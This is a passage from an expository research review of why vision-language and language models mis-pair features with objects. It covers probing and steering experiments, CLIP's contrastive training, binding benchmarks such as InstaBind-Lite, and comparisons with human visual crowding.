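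Individual models varied widely around the average. The probe recovered the correct obligation on 65% of OPT-1.3B's wrong answers but on only 8% of Pythia-410M's, which is below the baseline. It tended to recover the correct obligation on a larger share of wrong answers from models that did better on the task.

Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list of obligations fixed and changed only the noun in the question. The probe's predictions changed to match the noun and beat the baseline by 0.371 on average. This ruled out the possibility that the probe succeeded by detecting which obligations were in the prompt, or which came last.

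They then tested whether the readable information could correct the model's answers. Without using the correct answer, they pushed the model's internal state away from its own answer and towards the probe's whenever the two differed. This test used six pairs and a longer interruption.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% |
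| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% |

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 0.168 on average, though about four fifths of the total gain came from the first three. The intervention also turned between 3% and 36% of correct answers into errors. Random pushes of the same size corrected far fewer errors. In DeepSeek-Coder, even a push towards the correct answer corrected only 18% of errors, so the internal state at that layer had limited control over the output.

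The method stopped working when the pairs were not fixed. In one variation, a later instruction replaced an earlier one. In another, an instruction applied only within a stated part of the text. When the models got these wrong, the probe did little better than chance at finding the correct obligation. Stating the replacement rule in the prompt didn't help, as accuracy was 22.1% with the rule and 24.9% without it.

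These cases may involve a different kind of failure. To follow a replaced instruction, a model has to update the pair or ignore the old one. If it does neither, it has no correct pair to look up, and better retrieval alone won't fix the answer.

### What a probe's success leaves open

*Legible Failures* describes its readable errors as bindings that the model held but did not use. That may be too strong, because the probe trained on hundreds of examples of this exact task, while the model received no such training. The probe could have learned to use a signal that was too weak, or too mixed with competing signals, to determine the model's answer.

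The steering results have a similar limitation. If steering makes the model give the probe's answer, accuracy will rise whenever the probe is right more often than the model. The experiment shows that the internal state can control the answer, but not that the model normally uses the information the way the probe does. The two uses can differ widely, as Savietto and colleagues' colour probes showed.

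The kind of probe also affects what its success shows about the model. Huang and colleagues used a probe with its own attention to gather information from all of a vision encoder's patches, so the probe may do some of the look-up itself. The probe in *Legible Failures* was a simpler, linear classifier that received only the model's state at the end of the question, so it couldn't search the list. Its success implies that the model had already carried some information about the correct pair to that point.

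A probe's correct reading may be weak evidence of binding if the probe can read the wrong values equally well. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gave two entities different colours and tried to read both sets of colours from the representation of one entity. The correct colours were only slightly easier to read, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model, and the advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. The paper concludes that the model retrieves each entity's colour from the original text when needed, rather than keeping the pair in a lasting store. A probe applied before the question could therefore miss a pair that the model would later retrieve correctly.

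### A rival to interference, or its mechanism?

The interference view explains why some scenes are harder than others, and the look-up view identifies the step that goes wrong. In images, the two views complement each other. If objects that partly match a caption's "red square" attract some attention, the resulting position ID may be a blend of several places. Assouel and colleagues (2026) explain their results this way. The stray attention that Haputhanthri and colleagues observed in Qwen2.5-VL could be the start of such a failed look-up.

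But look-ups can also fail when entities have no features in common. The people and foods in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists were all different, yet the positional signal spread to neighbouring items. The interference view could cover both cases by calling this interference between tags, but it could then no longer predict that errors depend mainly on how many features the entities share, because nearness in the list would also matter.

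The readable errors in *Legible Failures* fit neither view neatly. If information about the correct obligation has reached the end of the prompt, the look-up has at least partly succeeded. The error may then come from competition between the right obligation and a wrong one when the model chooses its answer.

Choosing the wrong entity also doesn't always mean that a look-up failed. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested AI agents that can send emails, delete documents and change calendars. They never chose the wrong tool, but they sometimes used the right one on the wrong target, such as a different person called Alex. These errors resemble a look-up that returned the wrong entry, but some of the requests were ambiguous. If several old launch plans fit the description, the agent has no single correct document to retrieve, and its mistake is failing to ask which one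 the user meant.

A more direct test would examine which features appear together in a wrong answer. If a model looks up the wrong position once and describes what is there, it should name a real object that is in the wrong place or already in the caption. If it blends features from several objects, it should sometimes name a combination that isn't in the scene. The shared-feature grids can't distinguish these possibilities because they contain every combination of their colours and shapes. Varied grids could, although a new combination would not completely rule out failed look-ups, because the model names the colour before the shape and could look up each in a different place.

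## The view that training never demanded binding

A third explanation for binding errors is that training never required models to bind features to objects. A model learns whatever lowers its training loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are, and it may be able to lower the loss without learning which colour belongs to which object. On this view, better examples or a better objective should remove the errors.

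The argument is clearest for CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI released in 2021. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) notes that many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder and many text-to-image models use its text encoder. CLIP's weaknesses could therefore affect both kinds of model.

### Matching images to captions

CLIP learned from images and captions collected from the web. Each training step has three parts:

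1. The image encoder turns each image in a batch into a single vector, called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for each caption.
2. The model scores every image against every caption. The score is high when the two embeddings point in similar directions.
3. Training adjusts both encoders so that matching pairs score higher and mismatched pairs score lower.

In contrastive training, the matching caption only has to score higher than the others in its batch. Suppose an image shows a red car and a blue dog, and the other captions describe a wedding cake, two surfers and a horse. The word "car" is enough to pick the right caption. The model would need to know which object is red only if the batch also included "a blue car and a red dog", which is very unlikely.

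Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calculated how little this training rewards binding. In a simplified version, the model compares the right caption with one wrong caption. If the right one scores higher by a margin *m*, the loss is

log(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ)

For a model that treats each caption as an unordered set of words, the margin can be large when the wrong caption uses different words, and a margin of 5 gives a loss of only 0.007. When the wrong caption rearranges the same words, the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If a share π of the wrong captions are rearrangements, learning to bind can reduce the average loss by at most about 0.69π, which is 0.00007 for one rearrangement in 10,000 wrong captions.

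Even a model that always paired colours with the wrong objects would have only slightly higher loss than a model that binds correctly. The difference is about π times the average margin by which the correct model scores the right caption above the swapped one.

This loss does reward binding slightly, and Lo points out that a model with unlimited capacity would bind if it minimised the loss perfectly. Real training also compares each image with many wrong captions at once, so a swapped caption is more likely to appear than in the simplified version.

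The captions add to the problem. *FineGen* (2026) reports that those in standard datasets often leave out colour, material and texture. Longer captions don't necessarily help. They usually open with a summary sentence, and *CLIP Is Shortsighted* found that models learn to rely on it and neglect the rest. *SuperCLIP* (2025) describes an experiment in which replacing all the web captions with richer, machine-written ones made CLIP worse. A detailed caption also contains more distinctive words, which can make it easier to match to its image without binding.

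### The bag-of-words result

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made this argument prominent with *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022). In their benchmark, ARO, a model must choose between a correct caption and one with its parts rearranged. When the rearranged caption swaps two objects' attributes, CLIP chooses correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lewis and colleagues reported similar trouble with simple two-object scenes in 2024.

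Newer tests measure binding separately from attribute recognition. *CompoSET* (2026) uses two kinds of wrong caption for the same scene. One introduces a new attribute value, which a model can reject by noticing that the value is absent. The other swaps the values of two objects, so every word still fits the image. Across 22 encoders, attribute detection partly survived, but binding collapsed. The strongest commercial models partly closed the gap, but each comparison cost much more.

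These results show that CLIP's matching scores hardly reflect binding, but not whether the embeddings lack binding information or the comparison between them fails to use it.

### Information that matching does not use

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, examined CLIP's image and text embeddings separately. For each type of object, they trained a linear probe to read its colour or other attribute from the embedding of a two-object scene. On three sets of computer-generated scenes, the probes were right 95% to 99% of the time for images and 99% to 100% for text. But when matching the same kinds of images to captions, CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the attributes swapped only 50% to 58% of the time.

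With eight colours, random guessing would be right 12% of the time, but a fairer baseline is about 50%, because a probe could reach that by detecting which two colours are present and picking one at random. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to register attributes without linking them to objects, and probes still reached 66% on the image embeddings and 85% on the text embeddings. Embeddings can therefore contain some information about pairings even when training doesn't require it.

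The probes' accuracy on images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, although it stayed above 80% for text. In a search task, however, linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings detected whether a red sphere was present among green spheres and red cubes with over 80% accuracy for up to 35 objects. CLIP's own matching scores were at chance on the same task.

If the information is present in both embeddings but arranged differently, a simple conversion should make it usable. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix to transform the text embeddings, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers.

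| Test | CLIP | CLIP with the matrix | All of CLIP retrained on swapped captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| Animals with varied attributes | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 62% | 74% | 75% |

The matrix nearly solves the problem in the first two tests, which use generated scenes. The last two tests use photographs, and even retraining all of CLIP leaves at least a quarter of the answers wrong on those. Poor alignment between the encoders therefore explains much of the failure in simple generated scenes but less of it in photographs. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying images of single objects.

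### The binding function

Koishigarina and colleagues' probes could read attribute-object pairings absent from the probes' training. But their matching test measured only binding, whereas Lewis and colleagues had tested binding and the ability to handle new combinations together. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, studied new combinations. They define a binding function as the rule that turns a list of objects, each with its features, into an embedding. CLIP has one such function for images and another for text, and matching works only if the two produce compatible embeddings.

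CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene is close to the sum of two object vectors. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's gives an embedding that behaves like that of a scene in which the second object has replaced the first. Such a sum can preserve which features belong to which object, provided that each object's vector is more than the sum of its feature vectors.

In one set of scenes, a sum of features accounted for 71% of the variation in the image embeddings, and a sum of objects for 84%. For the text embeddings, the figures were 84% and 92%. Most of the variation therefore reflects which features are present. This may be why a caption and its swapped version get similar scores.

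Uselis and colleagues then tested whether CLIP builds its object vectors by a simple rule. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from lists of features, leaving out some combinations, and tested the predictions on scenes containing only those combinations. With enough training combinations, the predicted embeddings identified individual features over 80% of the time. But for images, they identified the objects at most 20% of the time.

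This suggests that CLIP has effectively memorised how to represent each combination. Even if we know how it represents a red cube and a blue sphere, we can't predict how it will represent a red sphere. If the image and text encoders memorise combinations in different ways, nothing makes their representations of a new combination match. If both used the same simple rule, it would also apply to new combinations.

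One such rule is multiplication. Suppose red and square each have the value 1, and blue and circle each have the value −1.

| Scene | Adding the features | Multiplying within objects, then adding |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (1 + 1) + (−1 − 1) = 0 | (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2 |
| Blue square, red circle | (−1 + 1) + (1 − 1) = 0 | (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −2 |

Multiplication distinguishes the two scenes, which have the same total under addition. It also uses the same value for red in every object, so the system doesn't have to learn each combination separately.

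Uselis and colleagues found that models can learn a rule of this kind. They trained CLIP-style models from scratch on scenes of one or two objects, then tested them on objects whose combinations of features had never appeared in training. With 400 possible objects, training had to include about half of them for the models to bind accurately. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was usually enough. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects included in training increased from 30% to 40%. Across about 500 models, those that performed best on new objects also had embeddings that a multiplicative formula predicted best.

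Using one vector per scene therefore does not make the failure inevitable, at least for two objects. However, the training differed from CLIP's in other ways besides its coverage of combinations. The text described single objects or features instead of whole scenes, and most experiments used lists of symbols instead of pictures.

### How much binding information a summary keeps

Two-object scenes are a weak test of how much a single vector can hold. In Huang and colleagues' 18-object images, the summary vector supplied less than half of the 39.9 bits needed to specify which objects were present.

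To measure this, they trained a probe for each combination of colour and shape to estimate the probability that the combination was present, given the vector and the correct answers for earlier combinations. The probes' total error on new images, which estimates the remaining uncertainty, was about 20.6 bits, so the vector supplied about 19 of the 39.9 bits, or 48.5%. This is a minimum, because a better probe might recover more.

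Part of that information concerns which colours and shapes are present. With that part subtracted, the vector supplied 42.4% of the remaining information about how features combine. A linear probe recovered only 0.8%, but a probe that multiplied parts of the vector recovered 37.9%. Much of the binding information in the vector therefore has a multiplicative form, as in the models that learned to bind new combinations.

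These figures come from DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, so they are a problem for the training explanation if it blames only caption matching. In a related test with seven colours and seven shapes, CLIP retained 47.7% of the binding information and DINOv2 41.8%. A version of CLIP that takes larger images retained 56.4%, so the loss depends partly on image resolution, not just on the training objective. CLIP also retained a smaller share as the number of colours and shapes grew.

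Embeddings are probably long enough to support binding. Lo shows that, in principle, embeddings of 512 numbers can satisfy the conditions for recognising and binding features in scenes of up to 256 objects. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the right caption would score higher than the wrong ones by a useful margin.

### Training on harder examples

If ordinary batches rarely require binding, an obvious remedy is to add captions that do. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this with NegCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained with rearranged captions as wrong answers. Lo measured the distance between the embeddings of a caption and its colour-swapped version in 18 text encoders, on a scale where 0 means identical and 2 means opposite. The distance was 0.32 for NegCLIP and 0.24 for the original CLIP of the same size.

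Some increase in distance comes from spreading all similar captions further apart, so Lo also calculated how far apart the two captions could be in each encoder while both stayed near a neutral list of the same words. NegCLIP's captions were 35% of that maximum distance apart, compared with 25% to 32% for the other 17 encoders. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the swapped captions, because NegCLIP also differed in its training images and in how much of the network its training changed.

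Training on swapped captions may not be the only way to improve binding. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) improved it in an encoder similar to CLIP by adding training objectives for individual phrases, such as "green tablecloth".

Vision-language models that answer in text have also been trained this way, with mixed results. Chodavarapu fine-tuned three of them on 1,996 multiple-choice questions about positions, colours, counts and parts. The wrong options were close to the truth, such as the opposite direction or the colour of another object in the picture. The table gives the models' accuracy on a separate benchmark of position questions, where guessing scores 50%.

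| Model | Before | Trained on all questions | Trained on position only | Trained on the other types only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6% | 60.8% | 64.5% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 62.8% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 66.1% |
| Idefics2 | 63.8% | 69.8% | 68.7% | 66.1% |

Accuracy on position improved mainly when the training included questions about position, as the training view predicts. Some of the improvement extended to directions missing from the training questions. When LLaVA-NeXT was trained only on questions whose answer was left or right, its accuracy on above and below rose from 65.4% to 78.8%, compared with 85.8% after training on all the directions.

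LLaVA-1.5 did not improve on colour questions, scoring 73.3% before training and 72.4% after. Its overall score on Chodavarapu's own test rose by 2.6 points with the images but by 5.4 points without them, so the model had probably learned patterns in the questions. No model gained more than about three points when the task changed to judging whether statements about position were true or false.

The carefully chosen wrong answers may not have mattered either. Training LLaVA-1.5 on the correct answers alone raised its score to 51.3%, and adding comparisons with the wrong answers raised it to 51.5%. A model can evidently pass a test designed to require binding by learning something else.

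### Shortcuts in lists

The same problem can arise in text. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small language model on lists such as "red circle, green triangle", followed by "the circle is item A, the triangle is item B". The task was to identify the red item. The model's accuracy was perfect on lists of up to eight shapes, the longest in its training, but averaged 37.2% on longer ones.

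The model had learned to match positions. It located red at the first position in the list, then selected the item whose shape also came first. This worked for familiar list lengths, so training did not require the model to match colours and shapes by content.

Buzeta and colleagues continued the training with pictures in place of the first list. A shape could appear anywhere in a picture, so list positions no longer helped, and the model switched to matching by content. It kept doing so when it was given text lists again, and its accuracy on long lists rose to 69.5%. Adding filler to the text-only training, which lengthens the inputs as pictures do, raised accuracy to only 57.5%. Combining pictures and filler raised it to 83.6%.

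Released models show a similar difference. On a text-only retrieval task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% and the language model it builds on, Qwen3-8B, scored 62.6%. The vision-language model also relied more on content and less on position. However, their training may differ in more than the images.

### When binding IDs emerge

Training also affects whether a model develops the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall". They then swapped the internal tags of the two pairs and counted how often the answer changed to the other attribute. A high rate means the network relies on tags that work for any words.

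The rate was 100% when any word could serve as an entity or an attribute, but fell to 44% when each word always had the same role in training. It was 23% with a vocabulary of only five words, but close to 100% with larger ones. A simpler network without attention also reached 100%, so varied data mattered more than the design of the network.

In a related task, the networks had to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB. Networks with small vocabularies reached 95% accuracy with little or no sign of a general mechanism, but developed one after much more training. High accuracy on familiar material therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can bind arbitrary words. The networks were small and the sequences were artificial, and it is uncertain whether large models develop the same way.

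### Where the three views disagree

The training view and the look-up view are compatible. Training may determine whether a model develops reliable tags, and a binding error may occur when the model looks up the wrong tag.

The conflict with the interference view is sharper. Campbell and colleagues expect training to remove binding errors only by making a model's codes less compositional, and so worse at handling new combinations. But the models that Uselis and colleagues trained recognised features and bound new combinations almost perfectly, without processing objects one at a time. Their scenes never contained more than two objects, though, and interference should matter most in crowded scenes.

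Some limits may remain even with ideal training. Lo considers codes that represent nested descriptions by repeatedly combining parts into larger wholes. If each whole has two parts, every extra level of nesting halves the difference a swap makes. When the code has 512 numbers, swaps are reliably detectable at two levels but not at three. This limit applies only to that family of codes, and a model that keeps the parts separate could avoid it.

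The human evidence on familiar combinations partly fits the training view. VanRullen and colleagues found that people can compare two well-separated faces or natural scenes with little interference. If CLIP has memorised combinations, it should also do best on those that were common in its training data.

But people's advantage comes from repeated experience with the same kinds of object, whereas Li and Webb's networks developed general binding when their training was varied and unpredictable. A model could therefore handle common combinations well and still lack a way to bind new ones. People can bind new combinations by attending to one object at a time, but if the training view is right, a well-trained model should bind all the objects at once.

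Familiarity also helps people only up to a point. In VanRullen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell when the two faces were closer together. Interference between neighbouring objects can explain that drop, but lack of practice can't easily do so, since people have a lifetime of experience with faces.

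## Which entities get confused

The human evidence predicts that models will confuse entities that are similar or close together, and will name the right features more reliably than they pair them correctly. InstaBind-Lite, a benchmark from Xu and colleagues, is the most direct test of these predictions on photographs. It has four types of question and 524 images, which show rows of three to six objects of one class, such as cars, cups or people, each in a different colour.

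| Type | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Position to colour | What colour is the leftmost car? | 1,773 |
| Colour to position | Where is the red car? | 1,773 |
| Colour of a neighbour | What colour is the car to the right of the red car? | 2,488 |
| Yes or no | Is the middle car red? | 3,546 |

Xu and colleagues recorded each object's colour and place in the row, so when a wrong answer matches another object, which they call a transfer, they can trace the error to that object and count how many places away it is.

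Gemini-3.5-Flash gave another object's colour or position on 5.79% of questions, and Qwen3-VL-Plus did so on 9.31%. Among five open models, the rate ranged from 13.65% for Qwen2.5-VL to 34.01% for LLaVA-1.5.

### Answers that match a neighbour

Between 77% and 85% of each model's transfers came from an object next to the target, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that neighbouring objects compete. If transfers came from the other objects at random, about 60% across the benchmark would still come from a neighbour, so the excess to explain is about 17 to 25 percentage points. The chance rate is high because most rows are short. A row of *n* objects has *n* − 1 neighbouring pairs out of *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so a random other object is next to the target with probability 2/*n*. That is 67% in a row of three, the length of about three quarters of the rows, and 33% in a row of six.

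The questions may account for some of it. "What colour is the car to the right of the red car?" is always about a car next to the one it mentions, so a model that merely repeats "red" makes an adjacent transfer. If a quarter to a third of all transfers were such repetitions and the rest were random, 70% to 73% would be adjacent. Miscounting has a similar effect, because a model that counts the third car as the fourth will give a neighbour's colour no matter how far apart the two cars are.

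Some preference for neighbours probably remains, but it could come from nearness in the order, as in the long lists that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied, rather than nearness in the picture. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate the two.

### How many transfers guessing would produce

The overall figures also mix questions on which wrong answers are not equally likely to count as transfers. When the answer is a position, almost any wrong answer, even a blind guess, matches another object's position and so counts as a transfer. A comparison with feature errors should therefore use only the 4,261 questions whose answer is a colour.

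The correction for guessing used in the human experiments requires knowing how many colours a model might name. Xu and colleagues describe their colour vocabulary as compact but don't list it, so the table assumes the eleven basic colour words of English. Given the benchmark's mix of rows, a model that guessed evenly among these colours would name another object's colour about 0.35 times as often as a colour absent from the row.

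| Model | Another object's colour | Colour absent from the row | Transfers after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.2% | 21.4% | −0.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 8.9% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.6% | 16.5% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.6% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 20.6% | 15.5% | 15.1% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 21.8% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.3% | 17.8% | 28.0% |

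The estimates for the two commercial models depend heavily on the assumed number of possible colours. With eight colours, both estimates fall below zero, and with fifteen they rise to about 2% and 5%. The three models at the bottom of the table make many more transfers than guessing would produce under any of these assumptions.

Xu and colleagues report that six of the seven models made transfers more often than they gave absent values. The exception was Gemini, which gave absent values on 9.66% of all questions. On the colour questions alone, only the last three models made transfers more often. The colour result fits poorly with the prediction that features are still registered correctly when their assignment fails. In Ivry and Prinzmetal's experiments with clearly visible letters, people almost never reported an absent colour.

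Some of these absent colours may reflect disagreements about colour names. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, asked five models to name the colours around a colour wheel and got five different sets of names. Qwen3-VL-4B called one swatch pink that would be red in a standard table, and Frontera Del Valle also thought it was pink. If an annotator labels a jacket red and a model calls it pink, InstaBind-Lite records an absent colour, or a transfer if the next person is wearing pink. The model may have bound the colour correctly in both cases.

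### Cropping the picture and listing the objects

Xu and colleagues also removed the competing objects by cropping each picture to the target, with a margin of 15% of its width and height on each side, and asked for the colour of the object shown. This provides a second baseline, because a model can't copy the colour of an object that has been cropped out.

"Transfers" still occurred on 9% to 16% of questions. A strip of a neighbouring object sometimes remained in the margin, but many of these answers must have matched another object by chance. They were more frequent than uniform guessing would produce, perhaps because models often default to common colours such as black and white, which other objects in the row are also likely to have.

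| Model | Transfers, full picture | Transfers, cropped | Accuracy, full picture | Accuracy, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.2% | 9.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 8.9% | 10.0% | 74.2% | 71.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.6% | 13.4% | 69.9% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.6% | 12.7% | 69.6% | 69.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 20.6% | 15.6% | 64.0% | 69.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 21.8% | 11.2% | 62.2% | 71.4% |
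| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.3% | 15.2% | 47.9% | 68.1% |

Only the last three models clearly made more transfers with the full picture than with the crop. A looser crop also reduced Qwen2.5-VL's transfers, by 3.3 points. The other objects did no measurable harm to the two commercial models' performance, though cropping may have caused other errors by removing useful context or changing the scale.

Accuracy ranges from 48% to 74% across models on full pictures, but only from 67% to 72% on cropped ones. Models that differ so much in other respects are unlikely to share a binding problem that persists when only one object is visible. The remaining errors are more likely to come from ambiguous colours or labels.

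In another test, Xu and colleagues told the open models to list every object in the row with its colour before answering. InternVL3's transfers fell from 14.0% to 9.7% of all questions, and MiniCPM's from 19.0% to 15.5%. Both also became slightly more accurate. Qwen2.5-VL made slightly fewer transfers but lost 2.7 points of accuracy, and LLaVA-OneVision got a little worse on both measures. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 54% to 32%, perhaps because it couldn't handle the longer instructions.

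Cropping helped LLaVA-1.5 greatly but had no effect on InternVL3's transfers. Listing the objects did help InternVL3, and MiniCPM benefited from both remedies.

### Lost detail and competing objects

Cropping removes the neighbours, but it also enlarges the target, so the improvement could come from better resolution. This is a serious possibility for LLaVA-1.5. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) reports that the model takes images of only 336 × 336 pixels. If a photograph is 1,800 pixels wide, a cup that spans 200 of them reaches the model about 37 pixels wide, or fewer than three patches. At that size, a patch at the cup's edge will often include part of the next cup. The same paper found that cropping made several models more accurate about small details without any training.

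Newer models receive more pixels, but the services that run them still shrink large images. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, asked 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. Dividing each photograph into as many as nine overlapping tiles raised the accuracy of four Claude and Gemini models by 11 to 15 points. Shrinking does not explain all of this gain, because Claude had received about half of the photographs at full size, and on those the tiles still added 12 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Vohra and Xu suggest that tiles also help because the object fills more of a tile than of the whole photograph.

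On questions that a model answered correctly with tiles but not with the whole photograph, the two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 5% to 9% for the Claude models. A model may therefore be confident about an object's colour even when it could not see the object. InstaBind-Lite leaves out tiny objects, so this problem should affect its results less.

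Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, came closer to separating resolution from competition. Their scenes contain an average of 48 other objects of the target's class, so identifying the target takes a long description, such as "the blue handled bottle placed on the topmost shelf of the rightmost steel rack". They changed the pictures in three ways:

- Cropping the picture around the target, which enlarges it and removes many competitors, raised the average accuracy of 13 models from 39.5% to between 48% and 49%.
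- Greying out everything beyond a window around the target, while keeping the target the same size, also helped most models. Accuracy generally rose as the window shrank. Painting out competing objects had a similar effect.
- Drawing a box or outline around the target in place of the description raised accuracy by 15.5 points on average, although the competitors were still there.

The greying result is the best evidence that other objects cause errors even when the target loses no detail. It isn't conclusive, since greying also makes the target more conspicuous. The third result points to a different difficulty, finding the right object. Some models gained more from the outline and others from the removal of competitors.

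Mundra and colleagues did not record whether wrong answers described another object, but the error rates suggest that many did. Models got a pillow's type wrong 26% of the time and its colour wrong 78% of the time. A model that looks at the wrong throw pillow will still get the type right, but will probably get the colour wrong. Another possible explanation is that colour is harder to judge in these pictures.

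### Similar objects

InstaBind-Lite can't show whether similarity matters, because every row contains objects of one class in clearly different colours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, compared same-class and different-class pairs of objects in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and DINOv3. A probe took the vectors of two image patches and classified them as belonging to the same object or to different ones. It wrongly joined patches from different objects 12 to 13 percentage points more often when the objects were of the same class, such as two chairs. The gap was just as large when the pairs were matched for distance or for size. A simple measure of patch similarity produced a gap of only 5 to 6 points.

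The probe also linked patches of one object less reliably when they were further apart. In DINOv3, the probability fell from 0.74 for patches less than three positions apart to between 0.5 and 0.6 for distant ones. The encoder's information about which patches belong together is therefore partly local, and it separates similar neighbours poorly. A later stage may add to the problem. *LookWise* (2026) reports that a model's attention often merges nearby objects of the same category into one region.

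In people, by contrast, exchanges depended on similarity in the feature that changed places, not on similarity in the objects' shape or size. None of these experiments on models varied that similarity while counting exchanges, so none is a direct counterpart to Ivry and Prinzmetal's experiment. Singal measured grouping in the encoder, but a model whose encoder partly merges two chairs could still give the right colour for each.

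### Typical colours and habits of language

A model might also answer from expectation. To study this, *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) created pictures of everyday objects in unlikely colours. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) used these pictures with two questions, such as what colour the strawberry in the picture is and what colour a strawberry usually is. It analyses cases in which the model answers "blue" to the first and "red" to the second, so models can at least sometimes distinguish the pictured colour from the usual one. *CounterCount* (2026) sets up the same kind of conflict with numbers, such as how many wheels or ears something normally has.

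Expectations about colour probably don't cause most transfers in InstaBind-Lite, because cars, cups and umbrellas have no single typical colour. Cropping reduced LLaVA-1.5's transfers by 19 points. A habit of answering "white" can't explain that drop, because it would persist after cropping, but it could explain many of the transfers that remained. Habits also matter in Mundra and colleagues' benchmark, where always choosing the most common answer scores 34% and several models do little better.

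The cleanest way to rule out such habits is to exchange two objects' colours and change nothing else. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) includes 9,366 pairs of pictures in which two objects exchange colour, shape or both. Frontera Del Valle tested Qwen3-VL-4B by exchanging colours among four coloured squares. Exchanging two colours moved the model's preferences in opposite directions at the two places and left its preference at a third place almost unchanged. A habit would have produced the same answer before and after the exchange, so the model must have linked colours to places.

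In the same experiment, changing the format of the answer options was enough to hide this ability. Qwen3-VL-4B chose the right colour 84% of the time when the options were words, but 22% of the time when they were angles on a colour wheel, where guessing would score 17%.

### People and models on the same displays

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, gave 1,250 people and three small Google models the same search displays and asked whether a plain yellow square, or a yellow cube in the three-dimensional version, was present among 4 to 256 items. Across 18 kinds of display, the models' error rates correlated at 0.82 with people's. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds because the displays ranged from trivial to very hard, and almost any system would find a yellow square more easily among blue squares than among a mix of yellow circles and blue squares.

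The models seem to have settled on "present" or "absent" according to the type of display, and this bias can produce false reports that resemble illusory conjunctions. When the display held only blue squares, they almost never reported a yellow one. When it held up to 256 yellow circles and blue squares, they reported a yellow square that wasn't there more than half the time. Treisman and Schmidt made a similar comparison between displays that contained both features of a red N and displays that lacked one. But in the hardest three-dimensional displays, which also contained both features, the models almost never reported a cube that wasn't there and overlooked up to 79% of those that were.

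Adding blue circles to the yellow circles and blue squares made the task easier for people but harder for the models. With 128 items, the change reduces the number of yellow ones from 65 to 43, so anyone who can ignore the blue items has fewer to check. Human crowding also gets worse away from the centre of gaze, and people did best when the target was near the centre of the screen. The target's position hardly affected the models.

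Newer models are much better at this kind of search. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, which is chance, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time. Even the weaker models' mistakes were nearly all missed targets. They almost never reported a red T that wasn't there, the mistake that recombined features would cause. Both stronger models also kept finding the target after Wick blurred the letters to a smear a few pixels wide, so fine detail did not limit them.

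However, clean letters on a white background are an easy case. When Mundra and colleagues asked about attributes in crowded photographs, six people answered 89% of the questions correctly, and the best model, GPT-5, answered 53% correctly.

### Crowding, overload or neither

People can remedy crowding by looking straight at the object, and overload by attending to one object at a time. For a model, the equivalents are a closer view and processing each object separately without changing the picture.

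By this standard, LLaVA-1.5's errors look most like crowding, because a closer view removed more than half of its transfers. The likely cause is a coarse patch grid that covers the whole image evenly, so the errors only partly resemble those of human peripheral vision. InternVL3's errors look more like overload, because listing the objects helped and a closer view did not. These two results are only roughly comparable, because the listing test included questions about position and the cropping test did not.

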